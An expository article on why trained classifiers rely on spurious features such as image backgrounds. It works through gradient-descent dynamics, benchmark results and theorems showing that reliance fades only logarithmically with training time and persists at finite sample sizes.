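# Why pretrained classifiers keep relying on spurious features, and what theory says happens with unlimited training and data

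## Spurious features, and what it means for a classifier to rely on them

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. Developers train it on examples that are already correctly labelled. If most cows in those examples stand on grass and most camels on sand, the colour of the ground predicts the label nearly as well as the animal's shape does. A classifier trained on these photographs will usually use both, so it may label a cow on a beach as a camel. The colour of the ground is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Theorists have tried to work out why classifiers use such features even when the animal's shape would be enough, and whether more training or more data would prevent this.

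The cows and camels example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) is a thought experiment based on an earlier observation about cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence; for one on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". In their main experiment, they trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 19% of new animal pictures from its training locations and 41% of those from other locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the surrounding scenery probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

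The animal's shape is the *core feature*, meaning that its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. Many papers call this an "invariant" or "stable" feature instead. As a rule of thumb, Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the variation suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

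The strength of the correlation, p, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At p = 0.5 the ground carries no information about the animal, and at p = 1 the ground always matches the label. With 1,000 photographs and p = 0.9, about 900 show cows on grass or camels on sand (the *majority group*), and the other 100 or so show cows on sand or camels on grass (the *minority group*). A classifier that relies on the ground can fail on *out-of-distribution* data, here photographs in which p has changed. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use the hardest such case, in which every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

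### How training settles on one classifier

Each photograph can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. The more cow-like the shape, the further right the dot lies, and the dot is in the upper half for grass and the lower half for sand. A linear classifier is a straight line across the sheet, with "cow" on one side and "camel" on the other. A vertical line uses shape alone, and the more the line tilts, the more the classifier relies on the ground. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get w·x, whose sign gives the predicted label. If y = +1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel, the *margin* of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the predicted label is correct and large when the example lies far on the correct side of the line.

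Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all the training examples, regardless of group. The loss is a penalty that depends on the margin m. Logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 3.05 at a margin of −3, 0.69 at zero and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Exponential loss, e^(−m), behaves much the same for large margins and makes the algebra easier. Both losses shrink as the margin grows but never reach zero.

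*Gradient descent* is the usual way to lower the loss. The average loss can be pictured as a landscape, where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction, recalculates the slope, and repeats.

Training data are *separable* if some linear classifier labels all of them correctly, as when a straight line has every cow on one side and every camel on the other. Usually many such lines exist. The *max-margin classifier* is the one whose line runs down the middle of the widest gap between the two classes. Formally, it is the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Half the width of the gap is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest vector gives the widest gap.

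Gradient descent converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, even though it isn't explicitly set up to maximize the margin. Once the weights separate the data, doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best and the weights grow forever. Their direction can still converge, and only the direction affects the predicted label. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it converges to the max-margin direction from any starting point, provided the step size is small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as both losses above do. The result is specific to gradient descent; adaptive methods such as Adam change the direction that training converges to. Convergence is also slow, because the remaining distance shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The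 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the weight vector while slowly turning it towards the max-margin separator.

### From a pretrained network to a linear classifier

Most developers now build an image or text classifier by adapting a network already trained on a large general collection, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes the adapted network as a *feature extractor*, which turns the input into a list of numbers (its representation), followed by a linear *head*, which weights those numbers and adds them up. A *linear probe* trains only the head and leaves the extractor unchanged, while *full fine-tuning* trains both by gradient descent. Averaging over ten datasets, Kumar and colleagues found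 that fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on test data like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted test data (59% against 66%).

*Last-layer retraining* combines the two. Developers first fine-tune the whole network by ERM, then discard the head and fit a new one on held-out examples. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced a version in which the held-out examples contain equal numbers from every group.

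Theory about linear classifiers bears on deep networks because the head is linear. A linear probe is a linear classifier whose inputs are a network's representation. If the representation separates the training examples, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to the probe, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses probes on this basis. Last-layer retraining is similar, since it is logistic regression on fixed features. The theorem fits full fine-tuning less well because the features change while the head is being trained. Even where the theorem applies, training may take a long time to get near the limit. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast retrained last layers approach the max-margin solution and found the convergence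 extremely slow.

### Reliance is not the same as error

Suppose shape and ground each take the values +1 and −1, and training gives shape a weight of 1 and ground a weight of 0.5. A cow on grass then has a margin of 1.5, and a cow on sand has a margin of 0.5. The classifier labels every photograph correctly, and would still do so if every cow were on sand, but a third of its output on a typical picture comes from the ground. *Reliance* is the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution, here 0.5. Errors begin only when this ratio passes 1. If the ground had a weight of 1.2, for example, the cow on sand would have a margin of −0.2 and be classified as a camel.

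In real photographs, this threshold varies because the core contribution varies. A clearly visible cow might contribute 1 and a cow half hidden behind a fence only 0.3, so a ground weight of 0.5 would be enough to misclassify the half-hidden cow on misleading ground. The same reliance can therefore be harmless on one test set and cause errors on another.

The ratio also makes sense for at least some deep networks. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores for a bird against a background are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

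### The benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

Most experiments on real images and text measure error on a small set of shared benchmarks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one of these, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. In the same paper, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, they also divided two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI, into groups. The fourth benchmark is usually CivilComments.

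| Benchmark | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender of the celebrity | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | whether a first sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second | negation words such as "never" in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
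| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic online comment | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 |

The CivilComments row describes the version that merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. A second version keeps the identities separate and has 148,304 training examples, with 1,003 in the smallest group, according to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

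In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so p is 0.95. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of those images right and every minority image wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy across groups, with one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute.

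Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard pretrained networks on three of these datasets until training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On new examples, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds, 94.8% for CelebA and 82.5% for MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. Near-perfect accuracy on the minority examples in the training set is therefore no evidence that a network has stopped using the spurious feature, since it can fit a few dozen atypical images by memorising their details.

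A network can have a low worst-group score even if it has learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a network on Waterbirds-style images with p = 0.95 and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they tested it on birds against plain grey, the figure rose to 93.7% (without backgrounds, the groups are just the two kinds of bird). The network could therefore recognise the birds, but on the ordinary test images it gave the background enough weight to misclassify some of them.

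### Two easy explanations and the case they miss

One common explanation is that the core feature is noisy. If shape identified the animal in only nine photographs out of ten, the background would supply information that shape lacks. The classifier with the lowest average loss on the training distribution would then use both, even if training had no flaws. Much of the early theory uses examples like this. But shape is enough to identify a cow, and the hair in a CelebA photograph is enough to identify the hair colour. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that in such tasks the best predictor for the training data ignores the spurious feature, yet trained networks still use it. The benchmarks fit this description only roughly. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, and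 Holstege and colleagues suggest that a MultiNLI classifier may really need negation words.

The rival explanation is that classifiers rely on spurious features because those features are simpler than the core ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls background colour "a very easy signal to use". The outline of a cow, by contrast, takes many layers of a network to compute. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a case where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone, while a third input agrees with the label most of the time. They prove that a small network learns to use the third input first. Differences in difficulty therefore matter, but they cannot be the full explanation, because classifiers also rely on spurious features when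 a straight line on the core feature is enough to separate the classes.

Nagarajan and colleagues built such a task from images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They converted each image into a long list of numbers, the core feature, from which a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly. They then added a spurious feature, one more number whose sign agreed with the label in a share p of the examples. As they raised p from 0.5 to 1, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on flipped test data fell steadily, even though the spurious feature was less predictive than the core feature for any p below 1.

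Puli and colleagues got a starker result with artificial data. The core input always equalled the label, a spurious input agreed with it 90% of the time, and 298 more inputs were pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples labelled all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on test data in which the spurious input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the training loss was around one billionth and test accuracy was still below 50%. However, Puli and colleagues had made the spurious input ten times as large as the core one, so it was the simpler of the two by Holstege and colleagues' definition, which counts a feature as simple when the data vary widely along it.

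These results are puzzling because the most obvious model of the cows and camels predicts no reliance on the spurious feature. Let the core feature equal the label, +1 or −1, and let the spurious feature be +B or −B, with its sign matching the label's in a share p of the examples. The photographs then fall on just four points, however many there are. Call the two weights a (core) and b (spurious). A majority example has margin a + bB and a minority example has margin a − bB. The max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that makes both margins at least 1. Any non-zero b lowers one of them, so a would have to be larger to compensate, and the shortest vector is therefore a = 1, b = 0. The value of p doesn't affect this solution as long as it is below 1, because the solution depends on where the points lie and not on how many examples sit on each.

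A theorem by Soudry and colleagues implies that a classifier trained by gradient descent on these four points loses its reliance on the spurious feature in the limit of infinite training. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and real photographs vary far more than four points do. Because of this variation, separating the few minority examples by shape takes smaller weights than separating the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a *geometric skew*.

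## Theory of training time: why reliance falls only with the logarithm of time

On the four points described above, gradient descent must eventually stop relying on the spurious feature. This dataset is simple enough that the equations of training can be solved exactly, which let Nagarajan and colleagues work out how long this takes. The ratio of spurious to core contribution falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. If the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label, no realistic amount of training makes the ratio negligible.

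### The exact solution

Let the spurious feature have size B = 1, so that a majority example has margin a + b and a minority example has margin a − b. The core weight a and the spurious weight b both start at zero, and the average exponential loss is

L = p·e^(−(a+b)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(a−b)).

If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights move almost continuously, and each changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. Time t is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so t = 1,000 could mean 10,000 steps of size 0.1. Writing a′ and b′ for the rates of change,

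a′ = p·e^(−(a+b)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(a−b))

b′ = p·e^(−(a+b)) − (1 − p)·e^(−(a−b)).

Both equations contain both weights, but adding and subtracting them gives two equations with one unknown each:

(a + b)′ = 2p·e^(−(a+b))

(a − b)′ = 2(1 − p)·e^(−(a−b)).

An equation of the form u′ = k·e^(−u) means that e^u grows at the constant rate k. Starting from u = 0, this gives u = ln(1 + kt). Therefore

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt)

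a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The first line is the majority margin and the second is the minority margin. Each grows with the logarithm of time, and the majority margin is ahead only because more examples contribute to it. Half the sum of the two lines is the core weight, and half the difference is the spurious weight:

b = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

As t grows, the fraction in the square brackets rises towards p/(1 − p), so the spurious weight never decreases and approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. The core weight grows without bound, roughly as ln t, and the ratio b/a falls only because a keeps growing.

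The ceiling on b is the value at which the two groups' gradients cancel. At p = 0.9, there are nine majority examples for every minority example. When b = ½ ln 9, each minority example has nine times the loss of a majority example and, because the loss is exponential, nine times the slope. The majority's total upward push on b then equals the minority's total downward push.

### The first step and the shrinking gradient

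At the start every example has margin zero, so all examples influence the weights equally. All of them push the core weight up. The majority pushes the spurious weight up and the minority pushes it down, which leaves a net push of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For p = 0.9 this is 0.8, so the classifier starts out with a reliance of 0.8. Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance between majority and minority examples that causes this push a *statistical skew*.

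*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same factor for a network modelled as a core part plus a spurious part. At the start of training, the spurious part learns at a speed proportional to the imbalance. If the spurious feature is strong enough relative to the core one, the expected loss on minority examples rises at first while the loss on majority examples falls. In the four-point task, the two features are equally large, and the minority margin grows from the beginning.

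Later training can shrink the ratio only by enlarging the core weight, which soon grows very slowly. With the exponential loss, the slope of the loss along the core weight equals the loss, which is close to 1/t once the training time t is large. Doubling the training time therefore adds about ln 2 = 0.69 to the core weight, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

The formulas give the following values for three correlation strengths:

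| p | Ceiling on spurious weight | Ratio at t = 10 | Ratio at t = 1,000 | Ratio at t = 1,000,000 | Time until ratio is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 7 × 10^8 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 9 × 10^47 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 3 × 10^100 |

For p = 0.9, the spurious weight is already 0.92 at t = 10 and reaches 1.10 at t = 1,000. The later decline in the ratio of spurious to core weight comes almost entirely from growth in the core weight, which is 2.0 at t = 10, 6.4 at t = 1,000 and 13.3 at t = 1,000,000. Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. Reaching a ratio of 0.01 takes t near 10^48, when the loss is about 10^−48. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number that small, so the computed gradient would be zero well before then.

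A curve like this can easily look as if it has stopped falling. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran gradient descent on 2,048 examples of this kind, using the logistic loss and a step size of 0.001, the spurious share of the weights seemed to settle at a higher level for larger p. The logistic loss changes the details only slightly. At p = 0.9, the spurious weight overshoots to about 1.14 near t = 50 and then drifts back towards 1.10, and the ratio at t = 1,000 is still 0.17.

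### When the remaining reliance causes errors

The minority margin, ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), is positive as soon as training begins, so the classifier labels all four points correctly at every t above zero, even if the correlation is completely reversed at test time. Errors can appear when the spurious feature is larger at test time than in training. If it has size s and points the wrong way, the margin is a − bs, which is negative when s exceeds a/b. For p = 0.9, this threshold is 2.2 at t = 10, 5.8 at t = 1,000 and 12 at t = 1,000,000. A weaker core feature, as with the half-hidden cow, has the same effect. At t = 1,000, errors begin once the core contribution falls below 0.17 of its usual size. More training lets the classifier tolerate a larger spurious feature or a weaker core feature, but each equal rise in the threshold takes far longer than the one before.

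### Starting from pretrained weights

Most classifiers do not start from zero, but the same equations cover any start. If the weights begin at a₀ and b₀, the only change is that the 1 in each logarithm becomes the exponential of the starting margin:

a + b = ln(e^(a₀+b₀) + 2pt)

a − b = ln(e^(a₀−b₀) + 2(1 − p)t).

As t grows, the terms containing t outweigh the starting terms, so the spurious weight b again tends to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), whether it starts above that value or at zero. Suppose a pretrained classifier has a core weight of 10 and no spurious weight, and developers then train it on data with p = 0.9. Its spurious weight is only 0.035 at t = 1,000 but reaches 1.05 by t = 1,000,000. A good start therefore delays reliance on the spurious feature, and larger starting margins delay it for longer because the terms containing t take longer to outweigh their exponentials.

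Soudry and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They write the weights at time t as the max-margin vector multiplied by log t, plus a remainder. In the four-point task, the max-margin vector has no spurious component, so the spurious weight lies entirely in the remainder. The remainder converges to a fixed vector for almost all datasets in which the examples closest to the max-margin boundary span the data. The equation for that vector does not contain the starting weights.

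Changing the data has a much larger effect than changing the starting point. Suppose the classifier trains with p = 0.9 up to t = 1,000, where the ratio is 0.17, and then trains on balanced data (p = 0.5) for another 10,000 units of time. The two margins become ln(1,801 + 10,000) and ln(201 + 10,000), so the core weight is 9.30, the spurious weight is 0.073 and the ratio is about 0.008. Training on the old data for the same additional time would give a ratio of 0.125. On balanced data the spurious weight falls toward zero, and the ratio drops below 0.01 after about 8,000 units, compared with 10^48 on the old data. These figures are calculated from the formulas and are not a published result.

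The calculation assumes fixed features, as in a linear probe. It also suggests why discarding the old head, as last-layer retraining does, could help. If a new head starts at zero and is trained only on balanced data, the examples push its spurious weight equally in opposite directions, so in this task the weight stays at exactly zero.

### The general theorem

Real images have many core features, and their contribution varies from one example to the next. Nagarajan and colleagues extended the result to such data under several assumptions. The core features must be enough to label every example correctly, and their distribution must be the same in training and at test time. The spurious feature must be a separate input that takes only the values +B and −B in training, and it must be independent of the core features among examples with the same label. In the training set, the core features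 must also have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority groups.

With the exponential loss, very small steps and a start at zero, the ratio of spurious to core contribution on any training example then lies, up to constant factors and for large enough t, between

ln[(c + p) / (c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M·ln(1 + t))

and

ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(1 + t).

Here M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives to any training example when its smallest margin is 1, and c = 2(2M − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero when p = 0.5 and increase with p.

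The proof follows the same route as the four-point calculation. Because the core features have the same distribution in both groups, their effect on the spurious weight is a common factor:

b′ = B·E·(p·e^(−bB) − (1 − p)·e^(bB)),

where E is the average of e^(−core contribution) over the examples. This factor changes how fast b moves but not where it stops. The expression in brackets is zero when bB = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), so the spurious contribution has the same ceiling as before. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues shows that the core contribution grows in proportion to ln t, and dividing one by the other gives the bounds.

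According to the equation, making the spurious feature larger or smaller than the core one changes how fast its contribution bB grows at first, but not the ceiling on that contribution. The initial speed is proportional to B², so making the spurious feature ten times as large, as Puli and colleagues did in their artificial data, makes its contribution initially grow a hundred times as fast. A very small spurious feature may stay far below its ceiling throughout a practical training run.

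The theorem establishes how the ratio depends on time, but it determines the amount of reliance less precisely. As p approaches 1, the upper bound grows without limit while the lower bound approaches a finite value. The lower bound also becomes weak when some examples lie far from the boundary, because M is then large. In the four-point task, the true ratio at large t is about half the upper bound. The theorem's strictest assumption is that core features have the same distribution in both groups. A random sample with a few dozen minority examples will almost never satisfy this assumption, and without it the max-margin classifier itself may use the spurious feature.

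### Why the cosine looks better than the ratio

Papers on gradient descent often measure progress by the cosine of the angle between the current weights and the max-margin direction, which is 1 when the two line up. Soudry and colleagues found that, for almost every separable dataset, the gap between this cosine and 1 shrinks as 1/ln² t. The slower 1/ln t rate for reliance describes the same process.

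In the four-point task, the max-margin direction is the core axis, and the ratio r = b/a is the tangent of the angle between that axis and the weights. The cosine of this angle is 1/√(1 + r²), or about 1 − r²/2 when r is small. If r falls as 1/ln t, the gap between the cosine and 1 falls as 1/(ln t)². Soudry and colleagues also measured the distance between the weights and the max-margin direction, each scaled to unit length. This distance falls as 1/ln t, like r.

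The cosine can therefore make the classifier look nearly finished when it still relies noticeably on the spurious feature. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the cosine is 0.986, although the spurious contribution is 17% of the core contribution. The loss is even more misleading. It falls as 1/t and is already 0.001, but the smallest margin divided by the length of the weight vector is only 0.82, where the best possible value is 1. Soudry and colleagues conclude that continued training can still improve a classifier whose training error is zero and whose loss is tiny.

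### Rough alignment comes earlier

These rates describe the end of training, but not how quickly the weights first turn towards the max-margin direction. In simulations in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026), most of the turning happened early, while the weight vector was still growing slowly. Bao then proved that, in this early phase, the cosine between the weights and the max-margin direction rises roughly as log log t, so it gains a fixed amount each time the logarithm of the training time doubles. A matching lower bound shows that gradient descent with small steps cannot do fundamentally better.

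Bao's theorem guarantees much less than full alignment. Let γ be the smallest margin that the unit-length max-margin classifier gives to any training example, with all inputs scaled to length 1 or less. The guaranteed cosine is about γ in general, but rises to about √γ on datasets where a few examples lie close to the boundary and the average margin is near 1. For γ = 0.2, the guaranteed cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

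Neither value rules out heavy reliance on a spurious feature. With a cosine of √0.2, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the max-margin direction is twice as long as the part along it. If the perpendicular part were all spurious weight, the classifier would rely more on the spurious feature than on the core one.

The four-point task is among the datasets that benefit least from the theorem. All four points are equally close to the max-margin boundary, so the average margin equals the smallest, and the theorem guarantees only cosines below 0.71. Any classifier that labels the four points correctly already has a cosine above 0.71, because its core weight must be larger than its spurious weight. Bao's formula for the required time also contains very large constants. For γ = 0.2 and an average margin of 0.9, the guaranteed time for raising the cosine from 0.1 to 0.2 is more than e^(10^27).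 The theorem explains the shape of the early progress, but the evidence that this progress is fast in practice comes from the simulations. Bao leaves a stronger guarantee as an open problem.

### When different steps help

Using a larger fixed step size is the simplest way to get further along the same path. Steps a hundred times as large cover a hundred times as much training time, as long as they stay small enough for the continuous equations to hold. But at p = 0.9, going from t = 1,000 to t = 100,000 lowers the ratio only from 0.17 to 0.10.

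*Normalised gradient descent* compensates for the shrinking gradient by dividing it by the current loss at each step. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that with the exponential loss and a step size falling as 1/√t, the smallest margin approaches its best possible value at the rate log t/√t, compared with 1/log t for plain gradient descent. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) reports that Ji and Telgarsky improved the rate to 1/t in 2021, with a constant step size of at most 1. The 2023 paper's own method, which repeatedly rescales the weight vector, converges exponentially fast.

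In the four-point task, the slope of the exponential loss along the core weight equals the loss, so each normalised step of size 1 adds exactly 1 to the core weight. The spurious weight still rises to 1.10, but after 110 steps the core weight is 110 and the ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.01. Plain gradient descent needed t near 10^48 to reach that ratio. These figures are also calculated from the equations above, and they confirm that the ratio declines so slowly under plain gradient descent because the gradient shrinks, not because of the size of the spurious weight.

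*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) constructs transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which each layer performs one normalised gradient descent step on examples in the input. Adding layers has the effect of training for longer, and the output approaches the max-margin direction for those examples.

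The benefit depends on the step-size schedule. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives margin rates for a family of normalised methods that compute each gradient from the full training set. The gap to the best margin shrinks roughly as log t/√t if the step size falls as 1/√t, but only as 1/log t if the step size falls as 1/t. In the four-point task, bringing the ratio down to 0.01 takes about 3,000 iterations with the 1/√t schedule, but again takes an astronomical number with the 1/t schedule.

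Normalisation can make reliance permanent when each step uses a single example. Li and colleagues constructed a dataset in which every input lies along an axis belonging to its class. On these data, normalised descent with one example at a time converges to a direction that depends on how common each class is and generally differs from the max-margin direction. Similar reasoning applies to the four points, which all have the same length, so every normalised update is equally large however small that example's loss has become. Over each pass through the data, the core and spurious weights grow in the proportion 1 to 2p − 1. For p = 0.9, the ratio of spurious to core weight therefore tends to 0.8 and stays there.

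Li and colleagues found two remedies. The first is *momentum*, which averages each gradient with earlier ones and brings small-batch training close to the max-margin direction if the average reaches far enough back. In their experiment with batches of 20 from 200 examples, a momentum of 0.99 worked well and 0.5 helped only partly. The second is a correction that removes the sampling noise from the gradients. In theory, it restores the full-batch result for any batch size, though with a slower guaranteed rate. Ordinary mini-batch descent without normalisation needs neither remedy, since earlier proofs show that it keeps the max-margin limit when the steps are small enough.

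Other recent work uses very large or increasing step sizes, mostly to lower the loss faster. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a constant step size of 1/ε reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), with the power depending on the margin and the rank of the data. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a simple schedule of increasing step sizes gives exponential convergence. The survey of earlier work in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) distinguishes methods that increase the margin faster from methods that lower the loss faster, which is an essential distinction for spurious features.

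A single huge step on the four points shows why. With the logistic loss, p = 0.9 and a step size of 1,000, the first step takes the weights from zero to 500 for the core feature and 400 for the spurious one. The classifier now labels all four points correctly, with a minority margin of 100 and a loss below 10^−44. The spurious weight is still 0.8 times the core weight, and the gradient is now far too small to change that ratio.

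The outcome is different when the first gradient points in the correct direction. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data spread evenly over a sphere and labels set by a linear rule, gradient descent converges to the direction of that rule for any step size. The first gradient on this data lies exactly along that direction, whereas on the four points it also has a spurious component of 2p − 1, which a large step magnifies. Networks may behave differently, since *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large learning rates to less reliance on spurious features.

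## Theory of finite samples: why a fully trained classifier still uses the spurious feature

On the four points, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, so endless training removes the reliance on it. On real images, however, the max-margin classifier itself uses the spurious feature, so the reliance remains however long training goes on. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this on the handwritten-digit task, Binary-MNIST. To build the core feature, they multiplied the pixels of each image by a random matrix and set negative results to zero. This gave 50,000 core inputs, enough for a linear classifier to separate training sets of up to 6,400 images. The spurious feature was a "colour" coordinate of +100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the core input vector. The max-margin classifier's accuracy on flipped test data fell as p rose, both on the digits and on two classes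 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

Like the ground in the four-point task, the colour coordinate takes only two values and is independent of shape among images with the same label. The tasks differ in their core features, because every cow in the four-point task has the same shape, whereas some handwritten digits are much harder to classify than others.

### How one hard example tilts the classifier

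A small calculation shows why this variation matters. Suppose the core feature contributes 1 for a clearly visible animal and 0.25 for a half-hidden one, while the ground still contributes +1 or −1. Suppose one photograph in 200 shows a half-hidden animal on either ground. With 1,000 photographs and p = 0.9, the 900 majority photographs almost certainly include a half-hidden animal. The probability that the 100 minority photographs include none is about 0.6.

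If the minority has no half-hidden animals, the core weight a and the spurious weight b must satisfy 0.25a + b ≥ 1 for the half-hidden majority animal and a − b ≥ 1 for the minority animals. The shortest vector that meets both conditions is a = 1.6 and b = 0.6, with a length of about 1.7, compared with 4 for using shape alone (a = 4, b = 0). This is the max-margin classifier, so gradient descent converges to its direction and keeps a reliance of 0.375 on clearly visible animals however long training continues. A half-hidden cow on sand has a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel.

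Adding one half-hidden cow on sand would end the classifier's reliance on the background, because the new condition, 0.25a − b ≥ 1, makes a = 4 and b = 0 the shortest solution. Adding more half-hidden cows on grass would not change the solution.

### The theorem on geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues generalised this argument by comparing two weight vectors that use only core features. Let w_all be the shortest such vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the shortest that does so for the minority examples alone. The ratio κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ measures the geometric skew, which is absent when κ is near 1 and grows as κ falls towards 0. κ is 1 for the four points and 0.25 for the half-hidden example.

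Adding examples can never shorten the required vector, since each example adds a condition. On Binary-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the length kept growing as they added training examples. The minority group is a small subset of the data, so w_min should be much shorter than w_all. The lowest-norm way to separate all the examples is then to rely on the spurious feature for most of the majority and use core weight mainly for the minority.

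Their theorem puts bounds on the spurious weight b in tasks that meet the assumptions listed for their training-time theorem, apart from the requirement that core features have the same distribution in both groups of the training set. For B = 1, its informal version is

1 − 2√κ ≤ b ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The proof of the lower bound starts by constructing a short vector as an alternative to w_all. The spurious feature contributes s = bB to every majority margin and −s to every minority margin. Doubling w_min gives the minority a core margin of at least 2, so setting s = 1 leaves the minority with a margin of at least 1. The majority also has a margin of at least 1, provided the core part puts no majority example on the wrong side. Nagarajan and colleagues found that meeting this condition hardly changes the length of w_min. The combined vector has squared length 4‖w_min‖² + 1/B², and the max-margin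 vector cannot be longer.

The max-margin vector must also be long enough to separate the data. Its spurious part adds at most s to any margin, so its core part must supply at least 1 − s on every example, which takes a length of at least (1 − s)‖w_all‖. Putting the two facts together gives

s ≥ 1 − √(4κ² + 1/(B‖w_all‖)²).

When B‖w_all‖ is large, this is close to 1 − 2κ. A similar comparison on the majority examples alone shows that s is not negative when the minority norm is less than about half the majority norm. The published theorem has κ where its proof gives κ², so the stated bound of 1 − 2√κ is correct but weaker than necessary.

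The upper bound comes from the minority examples. The spurious feature lowers the margin of each by s, so the core part must contribute at least 1 + s, which requires a length of at least (1 + s)‖w_min‖. But w_all separates the data without the spurious feature, so the max-margin vector has length at most ‖w_all‖. Hence 1 + s ≤ 1/κ.

For κ = 0.1, the stated theorem places the spurious contribution between 0.37 and 9, while the proof gives a lower bound of about 0.8. Comparing the minority requirement with the low-norm alternative, instead of with w_all, also tightens the upper bound, to s ≤ √(4 + 1/(B‖w_min‖)²) − 1. With B = 1, ‖w_min‖ = 2 and ‖w_all‖ = 20, the spurious contribution then lies between 0.79 and 1.06. The tighter upper bound is calculated here and is not in the published theorem, which Nagarajan and colleagues did not intend to be numerically tight.

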